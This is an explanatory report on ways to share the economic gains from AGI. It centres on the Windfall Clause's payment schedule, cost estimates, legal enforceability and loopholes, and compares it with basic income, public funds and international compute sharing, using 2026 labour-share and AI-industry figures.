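# Sharing the gains from AGI: the Windfall Clause, basic income, and international access to models and computing power

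## What there would be to share, and the choices every scheme has to make

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. If companies build such systems, much of the income that people now earn by working could go instead to the owners of the systems and the chips that run them. Most of those owners live in a few countries. Economists, AI companies and governments have proposed several ways to spread that income, including taxes, promises that AI firms would sign in advance, public funds that own shares in AI companies, regular cash payments to everyone, and international rules for sharing money, models and chips.

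People favour sharing the gains for different reasons. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different meanings of that phrase, mentions easing the burden of lost jobs, keeping the gap between leading and lagging nations from growing, and repaying people for the labour and creativity in the material AI models learn from. These reasons favour different recipients. A laid-off translator in Ohio, the government of Malawi and a novelist whose books were used to train a model each have a claim, but a scheme that satisfies one may do nothing for the other two.

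### Wages, ownership and prices

Gains from a new technology reach people in three ways. Workers may earn higher wages, because the technology lets them produce more per hour or creates new kinds of jobs. Owners of companies, land and machines may collect higher profits. Buyers may get cheaper or better goods, a gain that does not show up in wages or profits.

AI can raise or lower wages. Software that drafts contracts may make lawyers more valuable by letting them serve more clients. A system that does a lawyer's whole job competes with the lawyer. An employer can then pay either a person or the system's owner for the same work, and will usually choose whichever is cheaper. When that is the system, the wage becomes revenue for its owner. Lawyers who keep their jobs also lose bargaining power, because few clients will pay a person much more than the system costs. AGI is the extreme case,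 since by definition it leaves few tasks in which people have an advantage.

Automation raises the returns to capital, and a small part of the population owns most capital, so shareholders' part of total income could grow at workers' expense. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) lists this shift as one of four reasons for its proposal, along with lost jobs, social stability and stronger norms of developing AI for the common good. Under the proposed clause, an AI firm would commit in advance to give away part of any windfall, meaning profit so large that only an economically transformative advance in AI could have produced it. O'Keefe and colleagues expected AI to raise total wealth and treated mass joblessness as a possibility to insure against, not as a forecast.

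### A world that produces $1,000

Suppose the world produces goods and services worth $1,000 a year. This total is its gross world product (GWP). Workers receive $600 of it in wages and benefits, and owners of capital receive the other $400. The share of income that goes to workers, called the labour share, is therefore 60 per cent.

Now one firm develops an AI system that can do work for which employers pay $200 in wages. It charges them about $200, and they switch. Chips and electricity cost the firm $40, which leaves a profit of $160. Its investors need $10 of that to make the venture worthwhile. For simplicity, suppose that the chip and power suppliers employ nobody and that the displaced workers find no other job. Total wages then fall to $400, and the labour share falls to 40 per cent.

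Of the firm's $160 profit, $150 is economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to attract the labour or capital that earns it. The firm would have supplied the system for $50 and gets $200. Rent matters in designing a tax or a pledge because a government could, in principle, take almost all of the $150 and the firm would still run the system, whereas taking the other $10 would drive the investors away. In a real economy, rent is harder to distinguish from the return investors need. Investors who backed nine failed firms were counting on the tenth, so part of what later looks like rent is the reward that persuaded them to take the risk.

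The profit belongs to the firm's shareholders, whose shares, or equity, may also carry votes. If ten people owned the firm equally, each would have a claim on $16 a year. If a public fund held a fifth of the shares, it would have a claim on $32 a year without any tax.

Then rivals offer equally good systems, and the price drops from $200 to $50. Employers save $150, and competition leads them to cut their own prices by the same amount. The goods that used to cost $1,000 now cost $850.

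| | Before AI | One AI seller | Many AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 | $400 | $400 |
| Profit of AI firms | none | $160 | $10 |
| Income of other owners | $400 | $440 | $440 |
| GWP at current prices | $1,000 | $1,000 | $850 |
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| What the wages buy, at the old prices | $600 | $400 | $471 |

Competition has eliminated the rent, and buyers receive the gain through lower prices. But lower prices help people in proportion to what they spend. Someone with $100 can now buy about $18 more in goods than before, someone with $10 can buy less than $2 more, and a displaced worker with no income gains nothing.

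The example also leaves out growth, which could matter more than anything it includes. If AI doubled the world's output to $2,000 while the labour share stayed at 40 per cent, workers would earn $800 in total, a third more than they started with. Total pay can therefore rise even as labour's share falls. How the $800 would be divided between people who still have jobs and people who have lost them is a separate question.

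### Whether AI firms will keep the money

The best-known evidence that AI companies will not keep most of the gains comes from the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations, patents ran out, and nearly all the rest of the value reached consumers through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, the "many sellers" column is the better guide, and a scheme funded only from AI companies' profits could draw on only about 2 per cent of the gains. That could still be a lot of money, since 2 per cent of an extra $50 trillion a year is $1 trillion.

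But Nordhaus averaged across a whole economy over half a century, and frontier AI differs from the average innovation in how much it costs to enter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, a sum few rivals can match. However, customers can switch to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, when a leading firm raises its prices.

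In 2026 most of the profit from AI goes to a chip supplier, NVIDIA, which designs most of the processors that AI runs on. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, both roughly double the figures of a year earlier. It kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after the direct costs of what it sold. A margin that high suggests economic rent, although some of the money repays years of research. At the same pace, its annual profit would be about $260 billion. If world output is roughly $120 trillion, that is 0.2 per cent of it, above the 0.1 per cent at which a signatory of the Windfall Clause would start to owe money. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, so part of the gains is already being shared through ownership.

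Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year before, but by Nolan's account it made an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed chiefly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue compared with the previous quarter. This is the Nordhaus mechanism on a small scale, at less than 4 per cent of sales. A levy on AI developers' profits would have raised nothing from Anthropic that quarter, while one of the industry's suppliers was earning more than $20 billion a month.

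### Pay and jobs so far

The labour share in the United States is at a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). A second official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, was 52.7 per cent for the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

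AI cannot have caused most of the fall in workers' share of income, because most of it came well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charted the business measure from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to a range of mostly 54 to 57 per cent since 2010. Workers' pay is still rising on average, but owners' income is rising faster. By the Bureau's figures, hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation over the latest four quarters, while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent and hours worked barely changed.

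The jobs data show one warning sign. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to track millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations that AI can affect most, employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. This does not mean that 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs. The gap between the two groups has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

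Economists disagree about the cause, and some at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Rates began to climb in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI and interest rates by timing alone. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points to other studies that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, and notes that employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. That is some evidence against the interest-rate explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because when companies stop hiring for any reason, the people who have not yet been hired are affected first.

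So the case for a scheme rests on what AGI might do, since the measured effects of AI on pay and jobs have been modest so far. A designer can't know which of the outcomes in the last two columns of the toy economy is coming, so the rules have to work in either.

### Five choices

Every proposal for sharing the gains has to settle five things: what to collect, what triggers collection, who holds the proceeds, who receives them and in what form, and what stops anyone from breaking the promise.

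What to collect depends heavily on whether Nordhaus's pattern holds. In the toy economy, a levy on AI profits could draw on $160 if there is one seller but only $10 if there are many, and shares in AI firms would likewise be worth much less with many sellers. A tax on all spending raises money in both cases, though part of it comes from the people the scheme is meant to help. Instead of money, a government or company could share compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) or access to the models themselves.

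Some schemes run every year, while others start only after a triggering event, which the designer has to define clearly enough to prevent later disputes. Anthropic's third-quarter results show how hard this is. The company made a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, and an operating loss of $567 million. Leaving out share-based pay and charges tied to matching its employees' donations, it made an adjusted profit equal to 15 per cent of revenue. A clause that didn't specify which measure of profit it used would invite a lawsuit. The labour share has a different weakness as a trigger. It has drifted down for decades, and it would have crossed a 50 per cent threshold on one official measure but not on the other.

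Someone must then manage the money until it is paid out. This could be a treasury, an independent public fund, a charitable foundation or the firm itself. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted whoever distributes windfall money to be effective, accountable, legitimate to the public and acceptable to AI developers. Those aims conflict, because the public may see a foundation that reassures the companies as a private group spending public money, while a treasury that answers to voters may spend the money on whatever matters at the next election.

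Recipients could be displaced workers, all residents of a country, or people in countries with no AI industry. Universal basic income (UBI), the simplest form of payment, gives every individual regular cash with no means test or work requirement, and recipients decide how to use it. Computing power can help a country build its own AI industry, but a country short of electricity or engineers cannot do much with it.

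Whether the promise survives depends a good deal on when people make it. Promising away part of a fortune costs a firm little while the fortune is improbable. Once the fortune has arrived, keeping the promise costs a great deal, and the firm can afford the best lawyers to help it escape. For this reason O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the Windfall Clause in force before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits. They still worried about loopholes and creative accounting, and doubted that the Clause alone could deal with a firm that openly defied it. States break promises too. A new parliament can repeal a basic income, and a government can quickly halt chip exports.

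The table sets out four of the main proposals in their usual form.

| | What it collects | Trigger | Who holds it | Who receives it, and how | What protects the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Part of a firm's profit | Profit passes a set fraction of GWP | A distributor, still to be designed | Humanity broadly; form left open | A contract signed in advance |
| Tax-funded UBI | Tax revenue | None; taxes fall due every year | The treasury | Every resident, in regular cash | A statute, and voters who would miss the money |
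| Public fund | Shares, or money to buy them | A purchase, gift or levy | The fund's managers, on the public's behalf | Citizens, through dividends or public spending | The fund's charter and withdrawal rules |
| Chip-sharing rules | Chips, computing time or model access | A licence, quota or treaty | Chip makers, data-centre owners or governments | Other countries, as access | Treaty or licence terms |

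The Windfall Clause and universal basic income (UBI) are more complementary than competing. The Clause specifies how to collect money but leaves open how to distribute it, while UBI specifies the payment and can draw on almost any source of revenue. A public fund could combine them by collecting pledged profits and paying them out as a dividend. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be preferable to their proposal overall. But they argued that the Clause's supporters need to persuade a few firms instead of a political majority, and that its proceeds could go to people in any country, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home.

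## Writing a profit pledge: the Windfall Clause's trigger and payment schedule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He argued that such AI should benefit all of humanity, and that a company could follow this principle and still make money. It would pay profits to its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that among everyone on Earth.

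Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it at first, because they did not know whether directors could lawfully pledge shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe took up the legal question as an intern there in the summer of 2018. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled concluding that such a pledge was legal and that designing it was the harder problem. O'Keefe and five co-authors then worked out a design in a short paper and a longer report between 2019 and 2020.

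O'Keefe and colleagues' version differs from Bostrom's in how it measures profit and how much of it a company gives away. They measured profit against gross world product (GWP) because a fixed ceiling in dollars goes out of date as the world economy grows. They also replaced the ceiling with rates that rise in steps, because a company that gives away everything above a ceiling has no reason to earn more than the ceiling. On a profit of $5 trillion, a company would give away $4 trillion under Bostrom's version and $488 billion in their worked example.

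### What the pledge is for

O'Keefe and colleagues compared the payout to insurance for people who become unemployable through no fault of their own. Poor countries might need this insurance too, since many hoped to industrialise by offering cheap labour and automation could prevent that. The researchers worried about inequality of political power as well as money, because the shareholders of a dominant AI company could keep their influence for a very long time. They thought an early agreement would help stability, since people negotiate better before some of them are much richer and others resentful. Many AI companies had also published ethical principles that critics dismissed as "ethics washing", whereas outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a contract that specifies amounts.

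A company might sign a pledge to please customers, attract researchers who care about how their work is used, and make governments less inclined to seize or heavily tax its business. One precedent comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

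Profit is an imperfect guide to the harms the pledge is meant to address. In the toy economy of the previous section, workers lost $200 in wages whether one company sold the AI or many did. A single seller with a profit of $160 in a $1,000 world would owe $48 under the schedule below. Ten rival sellers with a profit of $1 each would owe less than two cents in total. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted this limit. They designed the Clause for the case in which a few companies grow extraordinarily rich, and expected other cases to need other policies.

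### The payment schedule

A windfall function is the rule that turns a year's profit into a sum owed. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six requirements:

- **Transparency:** anyone can work out what a company owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the sum depends on the size of the world economy.
- **Adequacy:** the payments are large enough to make a difference to the problems behind the pledge.
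- **Pre-windfall commitment:** a company owes small amounts before it earns a windfall, which tests the system and makes it harder to deny later that the promise was serious.
- **Incentive alignment:** an extra dollar of profit always leaves the company better off.
- **Competitiveness:** signing does not cripple a company against rivals that have not signed.

Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because a company cannot invest the money it gives away. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a schedule that addresses this by charging almost nothing until a company earns more than any company ever has. They offered it only as an illustration.

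The dollar figures in the table use the International Monetary Fund's projection of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

| Profit as a share of GWP | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | 0.9% |
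| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | 18% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | 47% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so the total owed never jumps. The 1 per cent rate is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20 per cent rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. Profit means income before tax. The contract would name an outside body, such as the World Bank, whose estimate of GWP both sides accept.

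O'Keefe and colleagues' main example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). That is about 1.9 per cent of GWP, so the company falls in the 20 per cent bracket.

| Slice of profit | Size | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
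| The rest | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10 per cent of its profit and keeps more than $4.5 trillion before tax. Nearly all of the payment comes from profit above $2.68 trillion. If it had earned only that much, a little over half its actual profit, it would have owed $24 billion.

### What companies would owe today

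When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company they could find above the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 per cent of GWP. NVIDIA has since far exceeded that share. Its latest quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and four such quarters would total $261 billion.

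NVIDIA would then owe 1 per cent of its profit above the first threshold. That comes to $1.3 billion using the IMF's projection for 2026, or $1.4 billion using its figure of $118.2 trillion for 2025. Either sum is about two days' profit. The actual bill would be somewhat higher, because the $65.3 billion is NVIDIA's profit after tax and the Clause counts profit before tax.

But it isn't clear that the Clause would cover NVIDIA. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it for firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating a windfall, which describes an AI laboratory better than a chip supplier. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in its latest quarter, would owe nothing. Even if all of its $17 billion in quarterly revenue were profit, it would earn $68 billion a year, about half the first threshold. Anyone drafting a pledge today would have to decide whether to include chip makers.

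The low bracket is meant to give companies and distributors time to practise while little money is at stake. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that profits would jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. But if NVIDIA's profit kept doubling every year, it would pass 1 per cent of GWP in about two and a half years. Few companies that size have grown so fast for so long, but drafters shouldn't assume that the practice period will last a decade.

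Assessing each year separately is also a flaw, because a company with uneven profits owes more than one with steady profits. If GWP is $120 trillion, a company that earns $1.2 trillion two years running owes $21.6 billion in total. If it earns $600 billion and then $1.8 trillion, the same total, it owes $135.6 billion. Companies near the threshold would therefore try to shift profit between years, for example by bringing forward spending. Averaging profit over several years would weaken that incentive. It would also be fairer to AI developers that lose money for years before making a profit, since the sketch makes no allowance for past losses.

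By the time of the podcast interview, O'Keefe had come to favour a trigger based on market value, the total price of a company's shares, rather than profit. Managers can lower reported profit by spending more, but they rarely want to lower the share price. A market-value trigger could also apply to a highly valued laboratory that makes no profit, though such a laboratory might not have the cash to pay.

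The rates themselves could discourage investment. In a discussion below *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, a former equity analyst writing as Larks gave the example of a project that returns 20 per cent a year. After a 25 per cent corporate tax and a 50 per cent pledge, investors would keep a return of only 5 per cent, too little for most risky ventures. That example assumes the top rate, which starts when profits reach a tenth of GWP. At the 20 per cent rate, investors would keep 11 per cent, still a large cut. A co-author of the proposal replied that the pledge would reduce innovation somewhat, but that its benefits probably outweighed the loss.

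### Is signing really cheap?

To estimate the cost of signing early, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion profit in 2060 and then owing $488 billion every year for ever. Money due in 2060 costs less than money due now, because a company can invest a smaller sum today and let it grow. They therefore discounted the payments by 10 per cent a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for capital. This valued the whole stream of payments at $64.9 billion, and the 1 per cent chance of owing it at $649 million.

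This figure is too low. Discounting at 10 per cent means dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting, but their formula multiplies by 0.9, which is like dividing by 1.11. The difference is tiny over one year and large over 41. The standard calculation is:

$488.12 billion × (1 ÷ 1.1⁴¹) × 11 × 1% = $1.08 billion

The factor of 11 converts the value of a single payment into the value of an endless yearly series that starts with that payment. If the series started a year later, the expected cost would be $0.98 billion. Either way, the expected cost is closer to $1 billion than to $649 million.

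Even after the correction, signing the pledge in 2019 was cheap by the standards of ordinary corporate charity. O'Keefe and colleagues compared their $649 million with the donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate giver of 2015, which gave $414 million that year in 2010 dollars. But the $649 million covers every payment a signatory would ever make. At the same 10 per cent rate, the corrected cost is equivalent to giving about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave.

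The discount rate matters more than the slip in the formula. A company's cost of capital normally includes expected inflation, while the payments in the example are in constant 2010 dollars, so a lower rate would be reasonable. At 7 per cent the expected cost is about $4.7 billion.

Timing and probability matter most of all. The table repeats the calculation at 10 per cent for a company with better prospects.

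| Chance of the windfall | First payment | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | In 41 years | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | In 10 years | $21 billion |
| 20% | In 41 years | $22 billion |
| 20% | In 10 years | $414 billion |

If payments start a year later, the last figure falls to $376 billion, which is still more than NVIDIA would earn in a year at its current pace. A board might accept a cost of $1 billion for goodwill, but it would struggle to justify $400 billion to shareholders. The legal argument for the Clause also depends on the expected cost being low when the company signs.

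O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive. They suggested that a company with a better chance of a windfall might promise less. But to bring the expected cost in the bottom row back to $1.08 billion, the company would have to cut its yearly payment from $488 billion to about $1.3 billion, and the pledge would then achieve little.

Nobody can measure which row describes a leading AI developer in 2026. But Anthropic has committed $895 billion to future spending, so it presumably expects large profits well before 2060. The claim that signing costs almost nothing was sound in 2019. It probably still holds for a start-up with a small chance of success, but not for the companies most likely to earn a windfall.

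O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a pledge could cost a company little and still be worth much to the public, because companies discount the future more heavily than the public should. If extreme inequality would do lasting damage, it matters almost as much in 2060 as it would today. They added that a signed pledge might reassure people about AI even if no payment ever fell due. That argument is less convincing, since few people would take comfort from a 1 per cent chance of a payment.

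### Who would hand out the money

The other party to the contract is a distributor, which receives the money and spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three designs for the distributor but did not choose between them. Each design balances effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and appeal to AI companies differently.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants to the most cost-effective projects. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The fund's charter would also give an outside party the right to sue managers who strayed from its purpose. Normally only state attorneys general can bring such a suit against an American charity, and they have little incentive to do so.

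The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe suggested in the interview that separate trusts of perhaps 100,000 people each would be easier to run, which would mean about 80,000 trusts for the world's eight billion people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that helped to develop the idea, has kept pairing the Clause with a fund that would belong to all humanity.

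The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health and infrastructure. An oversight body, with seats for governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives, would divide the money among the teams. Companies might like this design because it needs their expertise and makes their technology look good, but these features also make it the design most open to their influence.

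The trust is arguably the fairest option, but sharing $488 billion among eight billion people gives each only about $61 a year. That is a month's income for someone who lives on $2 a day, but it would make little difference to a displaced worker in a rich country. The grant-making fund could do more good per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which rated malaria prevention and deworming as more cost-effective than cash. But most of the best projects are in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. As a compromise, the report suggests guaranteeing every country a set amount each year, possibly in proportion to its population.

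### Why not just tax the windfall?

One objection to the Windfall Clause is that if a few companies earn trillions, governments could tax them and let voters decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax would often have more democratic legitimacy than a private arrangement, and that companies might be more likely to comply with it. They saw the Clause as an addition to taxation, and a pledge cannot legally stop a government from taxing the same profits.

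They defend the Clause mainly on the grounds that it needs no political majority and its money can cross borders. They also argue that governments that wait until the windfall arrives will face a company rich enough to outspend anyone who tries to tax it.

The argument about political majorities has weakened since 2020. It depended on boards being easy to persuade because the expected cost was low. A pledge also binds only the companies that sign, so the public gets nothing from a windfall earned by a company that refused. A tax applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and it can raise money at ordinary levels of profit. One extra percentage point of tax on $261 billion would bring in $2.6 billion, about twice what NVIDIA would owe under the Clause.

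The argument about borders has held up better. There is no world government to levy a global tax, and a country that taxes alone may drive profits elsewhere. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) devotes a chapter to the international effects of corporate taxes, including tax competition. A pledge can cover a company's profit wherever the company books it, and a distributor can spend the proceeds in any country.

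Even so, the host country's taxpayers might pay for part of the gift. Under the American rule that O'Keefe and colleagues described, companies may deduct donations of up to 10 per cent of their taxable income. The $488 billion payment is 9.8 per cent of profit, so all of it could qualify. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the deduction would reduce the company's tax bill, and the US Treasury's revenue, by about $100 billion. Legislators might then want a say in where the money went, or might limit the deduction.

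The Clause could also make taxes less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues told companies that signing might reduce the risk of heavy taxation, while telling the public that governments would remain free to tax. Larks pointed out the tension, and one author replied that both could be true, because a pledge doesn't limit governments' legal power to tax but may reduce their political will to use it. If a pledge did prevent a tax, the public could easily be worse off. On the $5 trillion profit, a new 15 per cent tax would raise $750 billion, about 50 per cent more than the pledge, although the country that levied it would probably keep most of the money.

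O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that a company might have to pay both the pledge and a heavy new tax. They suggested letting the company ask an independent global body to release it from the pledge. A fair and widely accepted global tax would justify release, unlike a badly designed national one. They left that distinction out of the contract because they doubted anyone could define it in advance.

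## Making a profit pledge binding: contracts, loopholes and competition

A payment schedule is only useful if someone can make the company follow it. AI companies have a mixed record of keeping promises that nobody can enforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on how well they kept the voluntary commitments that the White House launched in 2023, and the scores range from 13.3 to 83.3 per cent.

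O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a contract instead. For a contract to work, the directors must have authority to sign it, someone must be able to sue, the terms must define whose profits count, and a court must be willing to order payment.

### Whether directors may sign

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows companies to give to charity, but directors must act in the company's interest. The benefit can be as vague as goodwill. Under the business judgment rule, judges there rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake.

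A gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts use the tax code's 10 per cent limit on deductions as a rough guide. In the only Delaware case on this point, the two sides disagreed about whether a company's gift to a museum came to 7 per cent of its net income or more than 15 per cent. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case of an American court striking down a corporate donation.

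Under the top bracket of the schedule proposed in *The Windfall Clause*, a company could owe far more than 10 per cent of its income. The paper argues that a judge should look at the pledge's expected cost at signing, as judges do with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. Earlier that year the company had been valued at $100 million. He exercised the options in 2012 and 2013, for a total gain of $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

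The comparison suits a young company better than a leading one, whose expected cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge applying O'Keefe and colleagues' test could reasonably call a gift of that size excessive. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That gives them more freedom to sign, though probably not enough for a gift that large.

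Shareholders who object to a pledge have about three years to sue. In one Delaware case, a company agreed in 1986 to charter seven ships for ten years, and a shareholder challenged the deal in 1990. The court held that any wrong had happened when the company signed, so later payments did not start a new period for suing. By the same reasoning, shareholders could not wait for a windfall and then attack a pledge signed decades earlier. Even if they sued in time and won, judges are reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent outsider. The distributor should stay independent of the directors who sign the pledge so that it counts as one.

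### Who would sue, and with what money

Courts enforce bargains more readily than gifts, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor promise something in return, such as publicising the company's donations. Many American courts would enforce a charitable pledge even with nothing promised in return, but California and New York require evidence that someone acted on the pledge. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis of the Clause under English law, also recommends a promise in return.

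The distributor should be one body, or a few. If all eight billion people were parties to the contract, each would have about $61 a year at stake in the earlier example, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A single distributor would have the full $488 billion at stake. A public official could also watch over a company's promises. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) describes a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who oversees an arrangement in which OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the whole board of its business. An official has legal powers that a charity lacks, but also has many other cases, and a successor may care less.

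Whoever sues to enforce the pledge will face a very rich opponent. A company that owed $10 trillion for one year could rationally spend almost that much to escape the debt. The people who drafted the pledge, long before there was any windfall, might have had $10 million, a millionth as much. Courts have little experience with such unequal contests. When McDonald's sued two London campaigners over a leaflet in 1990, it spent several million pounds and they spent about £30,000, a ratio of a few hundred to one. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the campaigners had not had a fair trial.

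Money would probably matter less in court than these figures suggest, because adding more lawyers helps little after the first few hundred good ones. The distributor could also pay its own lawyers with a share of the winnings. American states did this when they sued the tobacco industry. The industry agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' lawyers earned more than $8 billion. The same percentage of $488 billion would be about $19 billion.

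The drafting is harder to fix, because the text stays the same for decades while the company can keep paying people to look for gaps in it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and that the distributor own part of the company and have access to any AI that would help the company in court. Drafters could also borrow from loan contracts, which often require a borrower to keep its accounts in a set way and stay in a particular country. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that good drafting solves only part of the problem, since it can't stop a company that bribes judges or threatens witnesses.

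### Whose profits count

Companies already move profits between subsidiaries to reduce their taxes, and could do the same to reduce what they owe under a pledge. Suppose gross world product is $120 trillion and a company splits its AI business into two subsidiaries that each make $1.2 trillion in profit. Together they owe $21.6 billion if the pledge treats them separately, but $250.8 billion if it combines their profits.

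O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. If Google DeepMind signed alone, its parent, Alphabet, could keep the profits elsewhere in the group and owe nothing. The pledge should also count the signatory's share of profits in companies it only partly owns. Otherwise, the signatory could keep its best business out of the pledge by moving it into a joint venture in which it held 49 per cent.

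A company might try to pay its shareholders before it pays the distributor. It cannot lawfully do this through dividends, because it can only pay those from what remains after allowing for its debts, including a binding pledge. But it could buy land or patents from its shareholders at inflated prices and record the payments as costs. The contract should require market prices for such deals and let the distributor have its own auditor check the company's accounts.

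### Selling the technology early

A signatory could also move its most promising technology to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think that directors would have no good reason to do this. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion, of which the pledge would take $2 trillion. Profit from a sale also counts towards the pledge, so the shareholders lose unless the buyer pays at least $3 trillion, and at that price the distributor receives no less than if the signatory had kept the technology.

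This assumes that everyone knows what the technology is worth. Suppose executives expect it to be worth trillions while outsiders value it at $50 billion. The company sells the technology to a non-signatory for $50 billion of that firm's shares, then gives those shares to its own shareholders. The $50 billion is too little to trigger the pledge. If the non-signatory owns little else, the shareholders keep most of the future profits and the distributor gets nothing.

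American courts could treat such a deal as a fraudulent transfer, or as a breach of the duty to perform contracts in good faith. English courts are more sceptical of good-faith duties. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises drafters to state the pledge's purpose at the start and to ban specific evasions. Its example is a rule that the company must give a day's notice before it trades intellectual property for shares, so that the distributor can ask a court to stop the deal. A day is very little time to prepare a case, but a long notice period would interfere with ordinary business.

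### What a court would order

If a company has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor can sue for a known sum. A breach before the windfall, such as a quiet sale of the technology, is harder to remedy. Courts usually award damages, and here they would have to estimate the value of a windfall that hasn't happened.

Suppose a company breaks a pledge that would be worth $5 trillion if the windfall came. Its researchers think the chance of a windfall is 50 per cent, but the judge thinks it is 1 per cent and so awards $50 billion in damages. By the researchers' estimate, keeping the pledge would have cost the company an average of $2.5 trillion, so breaking it saves an average of $2.45 trillion. An English judge who considered the windfall "remote speculation" would award nothing for it.

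*England & Wales & Windfalls* examines nine legal questions about the pledge and rates only one, the lack of good remedies, as a definite problem with no easy fix. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, but the company would push for experts who doubt that AI will progress quickly. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic prospect. But an English court might strike out that statement as a disguised penalty, and it would undermine the directors' legal defence that a windfall was too unlikely for the pledge to cost much. A convincing defence of this kind will also reduce the damages a court awards if the company breaks the pledge early.

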